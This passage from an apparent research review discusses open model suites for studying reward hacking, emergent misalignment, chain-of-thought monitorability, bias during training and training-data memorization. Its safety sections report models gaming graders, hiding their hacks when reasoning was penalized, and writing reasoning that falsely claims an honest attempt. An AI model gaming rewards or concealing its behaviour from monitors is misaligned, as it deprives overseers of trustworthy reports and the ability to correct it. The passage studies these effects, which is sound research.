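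With fine-tuning, researchers can also experiment on training itself. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), Sid Black and colleagues at the AI Security Institute repeated an Anthropic study of reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task. After learning to do this, Anthropic's models also misbehaved in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging work or cooperating with malicious actors, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a related study, lists the four models that Black and colleagues trained on programming-contest problems: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. GPT-OSS is only an open-weights release, but that was enough because Black and colleagues were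 studying the effects of further training.

Black and colleagues found consistent reward hacking, but emergent misalignment appeared only in some tests and not reliably across models or runs. Finished weights are not enough to explain why this differs from Anthropic's result. Earlier safety training may have taught the models to separate cheating on a task from wider malice. Or their pretraining text may have included many accounts of coding assistants that cheat but are otherwise harmless, so that a model that learns to cheat comes to resemble those assistants. Both explanations concern training that took place before the experiments began. Researchers can search Olmo 3's pretraining text for such accounts and train the model again without them, but outsiders can do neither with GPT-OSS.

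More fine-tuning could not show whether run A or run B produced the model, because both runs ended in the same model and any further training would change it in the same way. The same limit applies to a flattering assistant. If training on blunt answers makes it blunt, the developer has learned that the flattery can be removed, but not where it came from or whether the next model will acquire it too.

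The critic is still right about behavior and the effects of further training, which researchers can study without waiting for an open pipeline. Requiring one would exclude GPT-OSS 120B, which has almost four times as many parameters as the largest Olmo 3.

### Small models that a team trains itself

A team that trains its own model can save a checkpoint at every step, record the data order and plan its changes from the first batch. That lets it answer all four kinds of question, so no question strictly requires a shared pipeline. A private run is also the better choice for an unusual question, such as what happens when a model is trained on instructions and answers from the first step. Researchers have to train that model themselves unless a suite already includes it.

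One practical advantage of sharing is that the released run can serve as a control. Banaei and colleagues had to train only the altered version of OLMo 2's mid-training, because Ai2 had already published the unaltered one.

A shared model also makes disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose one team removes flattering replies from its SFT data and finds that sycophancy halves, while another does the same and finds no change. If each team used its own model, their results could differ because of the models' sizes, pretraining text or seeds, or because of how the teams measured sycophancy. If both started from the same Olmo 3 checkpoint, they can rule out size and pretraining text, then exchange data and tests to check the other explanations.

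Cost also limits the size of private runs, because larger models are much more expensive to train. Pythia's larger models showed a link between accuracy and how often terms appeared in the training data, which a team that could afford only a one-billion-parameter model might have missed. Small private models also rarely go through a full sequence of post-training.

The second premise therefore holds in a weaker form. Researchers can answer many questions with private runs, but others can check and extend the answers only if the team publishes its pipeline. The run is then a shared object too, even if it is too small or specialized to count as a suite.

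### What only insiders can study

The third premise faces a harder objection, that open suites give outsiders good access to the wrong models. The models that cause the most concern are far more capable than any open suite, and their developers train them with private data and much more reinforcement learning. Small open models may not even show deception in the sense that matters.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 support the objection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning, or chain of thought. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a passage that Cheng quotes, Google explains that this was a small run and not part of any production model. During training, words associated with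 reward hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. If the hacks themselves also became 26 percent more common, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader, and the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacks less often, although a run that differed only in the penalty would be stronger evidence. Outsiders with only the finished weights could not have reached the same conclusion. They would have found that the model often hid its hacks, but they would not have known that it had mentioned them more often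 earlier in training or that a penalty had affected its reasoning.

Other companies have made the same mistake as Google. OpenAI scanned its earlier runs with a system it had built to detect when training had graded a model's reasoning. It found cases and concluded that they were unlikely to have had substantial effects. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the nonprofit AI safety group Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's arguments for this conclusion. It adds that Anthropic had exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to grading in 8 percent of reinforcement learning episodes. Redwood could assess the arguments, but it had to rely on what the companies disclosed about their own runs.

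The other study, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), covers a much wider range of training choices. Monitorability is how well an overseer can identify important aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The study uses two stand-ins for it. One is how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, since a monitor cannot read unwritten steps. The other is how well a model can control what its written reasoning contains.

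OpenAI found that models reason better without writing when their base model has lower perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. Some changes in architecture also improved this unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures of both abilities imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026) had presented the lack of such control as reassuring.

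In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning, and asks every frontier laboratory to publish this relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done. However, models from different companies vary in many other ways, and perplexity depends on the test text and the tokenizer. A suite would allow a cleaner test because its checkpoints share a tokenizer and a recipe, but small models may not be able to do enough without written reasoning for the trend to show.

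Researchers can also use open models to find mechanisms that a laboratory's own study did not report. Black and colleagues added a KL penalty, which discourages a model from drifting far from its starting point during reinforcement learning. The model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning falsely described an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have kept the reasoning close to the starting model's style while the reward changed the solution. Anthropic's paper had not described this effect, which gives developers a second possible cause of misleading reasoning to look for, besides a penalty on the reasoning itself.

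Researchers could also use suites to test methods. Suppose someone proposes a way to tell from a finished model whether its developer penalized its reasoning during training. Researchers could train two versions of Olmo 3, one with the penalty and one without, and see whether the method tells them apart. A method that failed this test would be a poor choice for a frontier model, and one that passed would still need a trial on a larger model whose training history insiders know.

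The third premise is reduced to a claim about mechanisms and methods. No open suite can show what happened during the training of a particular Gemini or Claude model. Outsiders can learn that only through disclosure or access. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators for developers to publish, covering the quality of the written reasoning and the effectiveness of monitoring. Its audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none discloses all four.

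### Embedded assessors

Some outside evaluators now work inside the laboratories. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's reports but cannot veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

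OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Whether an assessor can answer questions about timing, origins or counterfactuals depends on which records the assessor can see. Querying the deployed model would settle only questions about behavior, while a training log could show that a grader had seen the model's reasoning. An earlier case suggests that an assessor can help establish such facts. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up a miscommunication about Claude Opus 4, whose reasoning had also been exposed to oversight during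 training. Anthropic appears to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid this exposure. An assessor can report such facts about a frontier model, which no open suite could provide, but readers cannot rerun the training to check them.

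## Training dynamics: when abilities and biases appear

Researchers who study training dynamics ask which abilities a model gains during training, in what order, and when its habits settle. Even with many checkpoints, the point at which a change seems to occur depends on how researchers measure it.

### How a checkpoint study works

The researcher first chooses checkpoints, taking more from the part of training where they expect the change. Yahia and colleagues tested the first 20 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 model and then sampled the rest at regular intervals. The researcher tests every checkpoint with the same questions, prompts and scoring rule, and plots the score against the number of tokens the model has trained on. Training steps are a poor substitute for tokens when the models process different numbers of tokens per step. By step 10,000, OLMo 2 1B has trained on 21 billion tokens and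 the 13B model on about 84 billion.

A jump in the plot may look sudden only because the checkpoints are far apart. One of Yahia and colleagues' tests, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,677 pairs of sentences. In one pair, the first sentence says that old people can't learn new tricks, and the second says the same of young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the stereotyped sentence more probable, after adjusting for length. In the main run of OLMo 2 1B, the score was 43.4 percent at step 300 and 54.9 percent at the next checkpoint, step 10,000. In the additional early run, which has more closely spaced checkpoints, the score rose gradually from 44.3 percent at step 1,000 to 50.5 at step 3,000, 54.0 at step 5,000 and 55.9 at step 10,000.

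Closer spacing also reveals more noise. In the same early run, the score rose from 55.3 to 58.3 percent between steps 22,000 and 23,000, then fell back to 57.1. A researcher who dates a change by the first checkpoint above a threshold may date it too early, because noise alone can push a score over the threshold. One remedy is to require several checkpoints in a row above the threshold.

Scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a model has to spell a five-letter word backwards and gets credit only if every letter is right. If its accuracy on each letter is p and its errors are independent, it gets the whole word right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3 percent to 17 percent to 59 percent. Most of the gain in the score comes in the second step, although accuracy per letter rises by the same amount in both.

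Some checkpoints can't follow a test's format, which may hide what they have learned. BBQ, another bias test, asks multiple-choice questions. Early checkpoints often gave no valid answer, and OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favored particular letters during pretraining. Because BBQ spreads the stereotyped answers about evenly over its three letters, a model that always answers A gets a bias score near zero, whatever associations it has learned. If it later starts to choose answers by their content, the bias will seem to appear then.

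Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem with arithmetic in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. The last pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B solved 15.5 percent of their word problems. But some models answered the question and then wrote another, and the scoring program could take its number from the wrong place. When Mao and colleagues cut off each output before any new question, the same checkpoint scored 53 percent. They kept the original rule for their main results because the cut can also remove part of a genuine solution. With that rule, a later training stage that only taught the model to stop after its answer could easily be mistaken for one that taught it arithmetic.

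### Do models learn skills in the same order?

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* tests what it calls the implicit curriculum hypothesis. Developers usually shuffle pretraining text, so models don't see it in a planned teaching order. According to the hypothesis, models still learn skills in a stable order that is similar across models, and learn combined skills after the skills they combine.

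The study used 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". A task emerges at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy a(t) passes a fixed threshold θ, which was 80 percent in the main analysis:

t* = min { t : a(t) > θ }

This gives each model a ranking of tasks from earliest to latest. The study compared the rankings of ten models from the OLMo 2, Olmo 3, LLM360 and Pythia families using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple operations on letters, then word forms, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. The rankings of Amber and Crystal, the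 two LLM360 models trained on very different data, had a correlation of 0.87.

Model size seems to matter as much as family. The order in OLMo 2 1B was closer to that in Pythia 1.4B (0.92) than to that in OLMo 2 13B (0.72). This suggests that the order shifts somewhat as models grow, even under one training recipe, which matters to anyone who hopes to learn about large models from small ones.

The agreement also depends heavily on the definition of emergence. When the study dated each task by the point where a model reached half of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.53, and for one pair of models it was below 0.1. The study attributes this to relative thresholds meaning little for weak models. A model whose accuracy peaks at 10 percent passes the halfway mark at 5 percent without being able to do the task. This is a fair reason to prefer a fixed threshold, but the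 fixed threshold has its own problem. The study put all the tasks a model never mastered in a single group at the end of its ranking, so the correlation between two models rises when they fail the same tasks. There is therefore good evidence that models become competent at tasks in a similar order, but weaker evidence that they start to learn them in a similar order.

Support for the claim about combined skills is more mixed. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. All three involved picking out the first letter of a text. The spacing of checkpoints may account for some of this. With about 20 checkpoints over a trillion tokens, there is one every 50 billion tokens, and tasks that emerge within the same interval are recorded as emerging together.

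The study also looked for the order inside the models. For each task, it averaged the model's internal activity over prompts the model answered correctly, which gives a "function vector" for the task. It then predicted each composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar vectors, without using any of the composite task's own scores. The predictions accounted for 68 to 84 percent of the variation in the curves, depending on the model. They were considerably less accurate when based only on simple tasks, so composite tasks have something in common that their parts lack. The study suggests using its tasks to monitor whether a training run is ahead of or behind schedule. Function vectors are less suited to forecasting, because computing one requires a model that can already do the task at least some of the time.

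### Stereotypes in OLMo 2

Yahia and colleagues tracked social bias through every stage of OLMo 2's training. They found that the 1B model's CrowS-Pairs score rose rapidly early on and then changed very little.

| Point in training | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 46.1% |
| Step 10,000 (0.5% of pretraining) | 54.9% |
| Step 130,000 (6.8% of pretraining) | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
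| End of mid-training | 59.8% |
| After SFT | 59.1% |
| After DPO | 59.9% |
| Final assistant | 59.7% |

About two-thirds of the rise happened in the first half-percent of pretraining. The changes after pretraining were all smaller than one percentage point, well within the differences between neighboring checkpoints.

Scores for individual categories moved in both directions, which the overall score doesn't show. Between the end of mid-training and the final assistant, the score for race fell from 60.0 to 56.3 percent, while the score for gender rose from 62.2 to 65.6 and the score for nationality from 53.2 to 57.9. Some categories are too small to read much into. The score for sexual orientation fell by 7.5 points, a difference of seven sentence pairs.

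A score of 50 percent is also an unreliable neutral point. An untrained model has no stereotypes, yet it preferred the stereotyped sentence in only 21 percent of the pairs about religion, probably because of the sentences' length and wording. By the end of pretraining, the figure had roughly doubled to 43 percent, which would look like a slight preference against stereotypes without the starting value for comparison.

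Yahia and colleagues suspect that models pick up stereotypes as part of learning which words go together. Since the training text is public, they could check. For each example, they measured how strongly the word for the group, u, and the descriptive term, v, are associated in a sample of the pretraining text, using pointwise mutual information:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) / ( P(u) · P(v) ) ]

The value is zero if the words appear near each other as often as expected by chance, and positive if they do so more often. From step 2,000 onward, the more strongly the text favored the stereotyped wording, the more strongly the model tended to prefer it, even after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. Pythia 1B showed the same pattern. This is a correlation, so it is weaker evidence of cause than the Pythia experiment that swapped pronouns in the data and trained again.

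The team also tested whether post-training changes how the model produces the bias. They added noise to the word that names the group, which weakens the model's preference. Then they restored the original internal state at one position and layer at a time to see where the preference came back. The pattern was nearly the same before and after post-training in OLMo 2 1B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. States copied from the base model into the assistant restored the preference about as well as the assistant's own states did.

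This comparison needs only two sets of weights, the assistant's and those of the base model it was trained from. The published OLMo 2 1B base model does not match the last checkpoint of its mid-training branch, so Yahia and colleagues measured how similar each one's weights were to the assistant's, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The published model scored close to zero and the checkpoint scored 0.995, so they used the checkpoint.

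They conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their results partly support this. Across 25 one-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data, the CrowS-Pairs score ranged from 52.0 to 59.8 percent, a much wider range than the later stages of OLMo 2 produced. But none of the post-training they examined was designed to remove these stereotypes, so its small effect is weak evidence of what targeted training could do. CrowS-Pairs also measures the probability of sentences in isolation, and an assistant that still assigns a stereotype high probability may have learned not to repeat it to a user.

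### Checkpoints as starting points

Two checkpoints can have the same test score but differ in how much they improve with a little more training. Mao and colleagues found this when they used checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B as starting points for reinforcement learning on generated arithmetic problems. The model solved 3.5 percent of the 200 test problems after 462 billion tokens of pretraining, and the same share after 839 billion. They then trained each checkpoint four times for 500 steps, rewarding correct answers. The runs from the earlier checkpoint ended between 3.5 and 8.5 percent, and those from the later one between 16.5 and 55 percent.

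One possible reason is that the test recorded only the model's most likely answer to each problem. The later checkpoint may have produced correct answers more often when it sampled several attempts, which would give reinforcement learning more successes to reinforce. Mao and colleagues note that they matched the two checkpoints only on score, not on the full range of their answers.

They call what they are measuring reachability, the best average score that a checkpoint can attain with a given amount of further training:

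Reach_B(θ₀) = sup_A E_U [ J( A_B(θ₀; U) ) ]

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, B is the training budget, and A is any training procedure from a set fixed in advance. U is the random choices made during training, J is the test score of the resulting model, and E_U is the average over those random choices. The supremum, sup, is the highest average that any of the permitted procedures can achieve or approach. A checkpoint's reachability therefore depends on the task, the budget and the set of procedures. After 462 billion tokens, the model that made so little progress in arithmetic scored 97.5 percent on questions about invented facts supplied in the prompt.

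Rewarding correct answers can teach a model something new as well as bring out abilities it almost has. To separate these effects, Mao and colleagues also ran the training with random rewards, which earlier work had found could improve Qwen models. A coin flip decided whether each answer earned a reward, so the rewards carried no information about which answers were right. Any improvement had to come from what the model already contained and from the prompts.

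| Checkpoint of OLMo 2 7B | Score before | Average gain, correct answers rewarded | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion tokens | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion tokens into mid-training | 13.5% | 85.9 points | 26.8 points |

In a separate experiment, Mao and colleagues trained the last two checkpoints in the table on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average, regardless of which of the two had written the answers. Better practice answers therefore do not fully explain the result in the last row.

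The effect of random rewards is erratic, though. Of the eight runs behind the average gain of 26.8 points, four ended between 59 and 77.5 percent and four at 17.5 percent or below. Across twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Fifteen random-reward runs from mid-training checkpoints ended at 50 percent or more, but all of them scored below 50 percent when answers had to follow the requested format.

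With results this variable, reporting the best run can mislead. Reachability is defined by an average, while the best of several seeds shows only that a score is possible. The best score also tends to rise with the number of attempts. If one run in ten succeeds, four runs have a 34 percent chance of including a success and eight runs have a 57 percent chance. Mao and colleagues used four seeds for correct rewards and eight for random ones, so comparing the best of each favors random rewards. Even after eight failures, the true success rate could still be as high as 37 percent. Choosing the best random-reward run by its test score also reintroduces the correct answers, because they are used to compute that score.

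The contrast between the two 3.5 percent checkpoints holds despite this objection. The earlier one averaged 5.3 percent and the later one 31.1 percent, and the later checkpoint's worst run beat the earlier one's best. Inferring a smooth trend from two points is less safe, because the best run from the checkpoint at 1,259 billion tokens reached 72.5 percent, but the best from the next one tested, at 1,469 billion, reached only 19.5 percent.

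### Why a change after a stage may have another cause

The checkpoints show when OLMo 2's score rose, but they cannot separate the possible causes of the early mid-training result. Mid-training may have taught the model arithmetic, since the data included school mathematics problems similar to those in the test. But the rest of the data mix and the learning-rate schedule changed as well, and pretraining had already brought the model to a point where correct rewards could raise its score to 90.5 percent. Separating these causes would require training several branches from the end of pretraining, for example one with the new schedule and the old data, and another with the new data minus the mathematics.

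Post-training raises the same difficulty because its stages come in a fixed order, with DPO always following SFT in OLMo 2. If a habit grows during DPO, the preference data may have created it, or SFT may have prepared the model so that almost any further training would bring it out. Testing more checkpoints would show more precisely when the habit grew, but not which explanation is right. A researcher could test them by leaving out SFT, changing the order, or continuing SFT for as long as DPO would have taken. Olmo 3's RL Zero models, which skip SFT and DPO, already provide one such comparison.

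## Memorization: what was in the data, and what it changed

A model trained on a benchmark's test questions may score well only because it has memorized the answers. OLMo 2's mid-training included similar problems, not the test questions themselves. Memorization is also a privacy problem, because a model trained on someone's address may reveal it to a stranger.

Memorization also makes it harder to tell how a model generally behaves. An assistant that refuses a dangerous request taken word for word from a published safety test may refuse such requests in general, or it may be repeating an exchange from its training data. Likewise, a model that writes out a plan to deceive its developers may be continuing a familiar story. Researchers who can search the training data can look for a source, then test the model with prompts that have no close match there.

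Researchers can measure a text's lasting effect on a model in several ways, and the same text can score high on one measure and low on another.

### Reciting a text

To measure recitation, Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, gave Pythia models the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and let them continue with the most probable token at each step. They then compared the result with the next 32 tokens of the original:

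score = (1/32) · Σ 1[gᵢ = sᵢ], for i from 1 to 32

Here sᵢ is a token of the true continuation, gᵢ is the model's token at the same position, and the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A sequence with a score of 1 is "extractable". *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) distinguishes extraction, a fact about a model's outputs, from memorization, a fact about its weights, so a model may have memorized a passage that it never outputs.

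A model can output a passage that it has not memorized. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) examined a procedure that searches for a short prompt to make a model produce a chosen sentence. The procedure made Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, which looked like evidence of memorization. But it also made the model produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

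Cooper and colleagues therefore run the same procedure on N control texts that resemble the suspected one but cannot have been in the training data. They compute

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

and claim memorization only if p is small. With 999 controls, four of which score at least as high as the suspected text, p is 0.005. On Wikipedia, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B completed 10-token endings from pages outside its training data about 24 percent as often as endings from pages it had trained on. Roughly a quarter of the apparent recitations were therefore just predictable text.

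The comparison can also reveal memorization that sampling would miss. For 50-token passages from books, the probability thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were as low as 10⁻²⁷. A passage can exceed such a threshold, and so count as memorized, even when its probability is too low for anyone to see the model produce it by sampling.

### A raised likelihood

Membership inference is the attempt to tell from a model's behavior whether a particular document was in its training data. Most methods start from the average log-likelihood of the document's tokens, where T is their number:

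L_M(d) = (1/T) · Σ log P_M(xₜ | earlier tokens)

Because easily predicted documents also score high, some methods subtract the value from a reference model that did not train on the document.

To test a membership inference method, researchers need documents the model trained on and documents it didn't that are otherwise alike. Many benchmarks compare older documents with ones published after the training data was collected, and these can differ in topic and style. Banaei and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers with no access to the model beat the best reported methods on several such benchmarks. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using intermediate checkpoints. Text used in training just before a checkpoint comes from the same distribution as text used just after it, but the checkpoint has trained only on the earlier text. Any model with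 public data and checkpoints can therefore be used to test membership inference methods, and Wang and colleagues did this with Pythia and OLMo models.

*OLMo-Detect* (2026) instead matches the two groups on text quality, date and vocabulary. Banaei and colleagues report that Min-K%, a common method that uses only a document's least probable tokens, reached an average AUC of 0.66 on these matched sets. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen training document scores higher than a randomly chosen outside one, so guessing gives 0.5. On Banaei and colleagues' own documents, which they also matched on how predictable the text is, Min-K% reached only 0.527. The two experiments used different models and documents, but the gap suggests that much of what Min-K% detects is predictability.

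### The difference one document makes

The third measure asks how much worse the model would predict a document if it had never trained on it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define this as

mem(x) = E[ A(S, x) | x in S ] − E[ A(S, x) | x not in S ]

where S is a random part of the training data and A(S, x) is the share of x's tokens that a model trained on S predicts correctly. E is the average over many such models.

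To estimate how much training on a document raises a model's accuracy on it, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models for each of three text collections. Each model trained on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and 300 had not. A news item written in capitals scored 0.65, meaning that training on it raised accuracy on its tokens by 65 percentage points. Notices about stock options, which follow a template, scored about 0.04. A model may reproduce such a template easily, but removing one of its many copies from the training data barely changes the model. The hardest texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them did not learn them.

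Training 400 large models would cost far too much. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) randomizes the documents instead. Hubble is an open suite of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, built for research on memorization. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, invented biographies and test questions into the training data, randomly choosing whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Researchers can then estimate the effect of repetition by comparing texts within one model. They also found that models memorized the inserted texts less when the rest of the training data was larger.

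### Predicting memorization in Pythia

A developer worried about private text in the training data would like to know before an expensive run whether the model will memorize it. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues tested whether smaller models or early checkpoints could predict which sequences the finished 12-billion-parameter Pythia model would reproduce. They chose Pythia partly because its models were all trained on data in the same order.

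| Predictor | Share of its memorized sequences that the final 12B model also memorized (precision) | Share of the final model's memorized sequences that it identified (recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished 70M model | 95.6% | 19.7% |
| Finished 1.4B model | 92.6% | 55.4% |
| Finished 6.9B model | 88.4% | 79.5% |
| 12B model, 16% of the way through training | 91.8% | 50.0% |
| 12B model, 86% of the way through training | 94.3% | 91.6% |

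Recall matters more than precision here, because a false alarm wastes only a small test run, while a missed sequence can leak from the finished model. If a small model reproduces a private passage, that is a reliable sign that the finished model will too, but failure to reproduce it is only weak evidence that the passage is safe. An earlier draft reported much higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues later corrected the error.

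Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, returned to Pythia to study how memorization develops. They split the change in a sequence's loss at one training step into contributions from different parts of the update:

Δloss(x) = − Σ ‖Φ(x)‖ · ‖u‖ · cos(Φ(x), u)

The sum runs over the parts u of the update, such as the part due to one training sequence or to weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Φ(x) is the gradient of x's loss, averaged over the step. The three factors are how sensitive the loss on x is to changes in the weights, how large the update is, and how closely the directions of Φ(x) and the update agree. The update lowers the loss on x when the cosine is positive and pushes the model towards forgetting x when it is negative.

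For each model size, the study used 64 memorized sequences and 64 controls. Half of the memorized sequences were "recited", with more than five copies in the training data, and half were "recollected", with five or fewer. In Pythia 1B, the loss on recited sequences had diverged from the loss on controls by about step 256 of 143,000, and the loss on recollected sequences had done so by about step 1,000. Updates from the rest of the data tended to weaken the memorization of recited sequences, especially in the lower layers, but had little average effect on recollected ones. Eichin and colleagues conclude that recited text needs many copies because other training keeps overwriting it.

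The formula requires the actual update, which depends on the optimizer state, and Pythia's checkpoints don't include it. Eichin and colleagues simulated an update at each checkpoint instead. They left out the running average of past gradients and estimated the average of squared gradients. With Pythia's settings, that average mostly reflects the last 20 steps or so, so they assumed that fresh gradients at the checkpoint would have similar statistics. They computed gradients for 256 separate sequences and, for each weight, combined their mean ḡ and variance s² as

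v = max(ḡ² − s²/256, 0) + s²/1024

The 1,024 is the number of sequences in a Pythia batch. The correction is needed because averages over fewer sequences are noisier, which would make the squared gradients too large. Eichin and colleagues estimate the resulting error in the update at about 4 percent if the noise is Gaussian. They also inserted the studied sequences into the simulated batches instead of finding where each one occurred in training. The results therefore describe the effect those sequences would have had at each checkpoint. Leaving out the first average may also bias the results.

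With these measurements and the loss, a simple classifier at step 10,000 correctly labeled 90.6 percent of Pythia 1B's sequences as memorized or not, compared with 84.4 percent with the loss alone. The difference is eight sequences out of 128. The sample was chosen so that half its sequences were memorized, so the accuracy can't be compared with the 2023 results, which cover all the sequences in part of the training data. Eichin and colleagues also could not reproduce 10 to 20 percent of the recitations recorded in 2023. They suspect small numerical differences between machines, since a single changed token fails the 32-token test.

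### What models recite without a targeted prompt

Most extraction studies prompt a model with the start of a training document. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared this "prefix attack" with more ordinary prompts. They tested Comma, a Danish model derived from Comma, and Olmo 3 32B, all base models with public training data. For every output, they searched the model's training text for matching passages.

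Barmina and colleagues used a suffix array to search trillions of tokens quickly. This index lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by what follows, so all occurrences of a phrase sit next to each other and a program can find them in a few steps. For Olmo 3's roughly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, the index took up 52 terabytes and required 60,000 to 70,000 CPU-hours, or about six weeks on a 64-core server. The researchers also used it to choose the prompts. Of 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers, they removed the 826 that occurred in Olmo 3's data.

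OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74 percent of 50-token endings from its training data and 0.02 percent of endings from elsewhere. A long match is an output that shares at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data, which Cooper and colleagues found almost never happens by chance. Prompts made of everyday sentences produced a long match in 0.4 to 0.9 percent of outputs, depending on the model and the collection searched. Prefix attacks produced one in 9.0 to 13.6 percent of outputs. With no prompt, Olmo 3 produced one in 41.4 percent.

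Most of this unprompted text was harmless. Barmina and colleagues examined 100 matched outputs from Olmo 3, and 72 were coding exercises or other code. But 6.6 percent of Comma's unprompted outputs contained long passages that occur only once in its training data. A low rate of reproduction under prefix attacks therefore does not guarantee a low rate in other settings. The study did not cover assistants, whose post-training may change how often they reproduce training text, and its search could not detect paraphrases.

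### The OLMo 2 experiment

A search can show that a document was in the training data, but not how it changed the model. Banaei and colleagues measured this effect with their counterfactual run of OLMo 2 1B's mid-training. They gathered new documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, then searched OLMo 2's training data for overlaps of 40 words or more and removed 156 candidates that had them. They separately analyzed documents that were synthetic or edited versions of known pages.

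They then formed 7,814 pairs of documents. The two documents in each pair came from the same source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model before mid-training. They inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, and held out the other. The inserted documents, some repeated up to 32 times, replaced 0.135 percent of the training tokens.

Ai2's own run with the same seed served as the control. For each document, Banaei and colleagues computed the gain, which is the difference in average log-likelihood between the altered run and the control:

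gain(d) = L_altered(d) − L_control(d)

They then subtracted the held-out partner's gain from the inserted document's gain and averaged the result over all N pairs:

effect = (1/N) · Σ [ gain(inserted) − gain(held out) ]

For the 4,832 pairs of unseen documents that appeared once, the effect was +0.0221 nats (natural-log units) per token, so training on a document once raised the probability of each of its tokens by about 2.2 percent on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4 percent of pairs.

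#### Why documents outside the training data also gained

The partners matter because documents that neither run had trained on also became more probable in the altered run. Held-out arXiv papers gained 0.0421 nats per token, nearly twice the additional 0.0232 that arXiv papers gained from being inserted. The altered run had trained on many other arXiv papers, so it had probably learned the vocabulary, phrasing and layout they share. ArXiv papers supplied 90 percent of the inserted tokens, and held-out arXiv papers gained far more than held-out Wikipedia pages (0.0107) or StackExchange posts (0.0066).

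Some of the gain may come from differences in hardware and software, since Banaei and colleagues used 16 GPUs and Ai2 used 256. They consider the data a better explanation because the largest gain was in the field with the most inserted text. Without the held-out partners, they would have overestimated the effect of training on a document about twofold.

#### One document or many

A clear average effect was not enough to identify individual documents. With the control as the reference model, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of held-out documents, the test detected only 3.8 percent of the inserted ones. In a pool of 100,000 documents of which 200 were in the training data, the test would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 998.

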